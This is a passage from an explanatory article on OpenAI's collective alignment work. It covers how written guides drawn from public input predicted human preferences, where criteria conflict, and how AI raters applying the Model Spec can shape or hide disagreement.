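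OpenAI tested the guides on new responses to 140 prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, both among participants returning from the first survey and among 297 new people from 31 countries. The guides predicted the group's overall ranking better than individual choices. When the researchers averaged participants' rankings for each prompt, the scores matched about 75% of the resulting comparisons.

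Written criteria can also be easier to dispute than a reward, because readers can see where they conflict. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The shorter guide called for a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat's response left a blank for the family's own belief and said that other families may believe differently. It was scored as meeting both criteria, though another reader could reasonably have said that it met only the first.

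### When AI raters replace labelers

When AI raters apply written rules, the people who draft the rules gain influence, and so does the model that interprets them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. This is an advantage, but people debating the wording may not know how the AI rater will interpret it.

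OpenAI gives the example of a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. If a user asks for a speech against immigration, one AI rater might rank a forceful speech highest, while another might favor one that also mentions opposing arguments. Either ranking could fit the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the Model Spec. Earlier labelers may therefore influence the results even when no labeler judges the new responses.

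A single AI rater can also hide disagreement. If it always picks the same response, a contested pair looks unanimous, as it does when a developer records only the majority's choice. An AI rater that misinterprets a rule may also make the same mistake every time, so repeating the question won't reliably correct it.

Specific rules leave less room for interpretation. According to *C3AI*, earlier research found that a few general principles about the good of humanity could make an assistant relatively harmless, but that specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. But as rules become more specific, someone has to write more of them, and the public is less likely to have considered each one.

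Public consultation is still one of several influences on OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in. OpenAI also revises the spec in response to what it learns from users and from new capabilities.

Developers could check how much the ratings depend on the AI rater by having models from several companies apply the same rules to the same responses. They could then show the cases where the models disagree to the people whose views shaped the rules, and ask those people which interpretation they intended. OpenAI has called for tests with different models and acknowledges that confirming a proposed rule would require going back to people directly.
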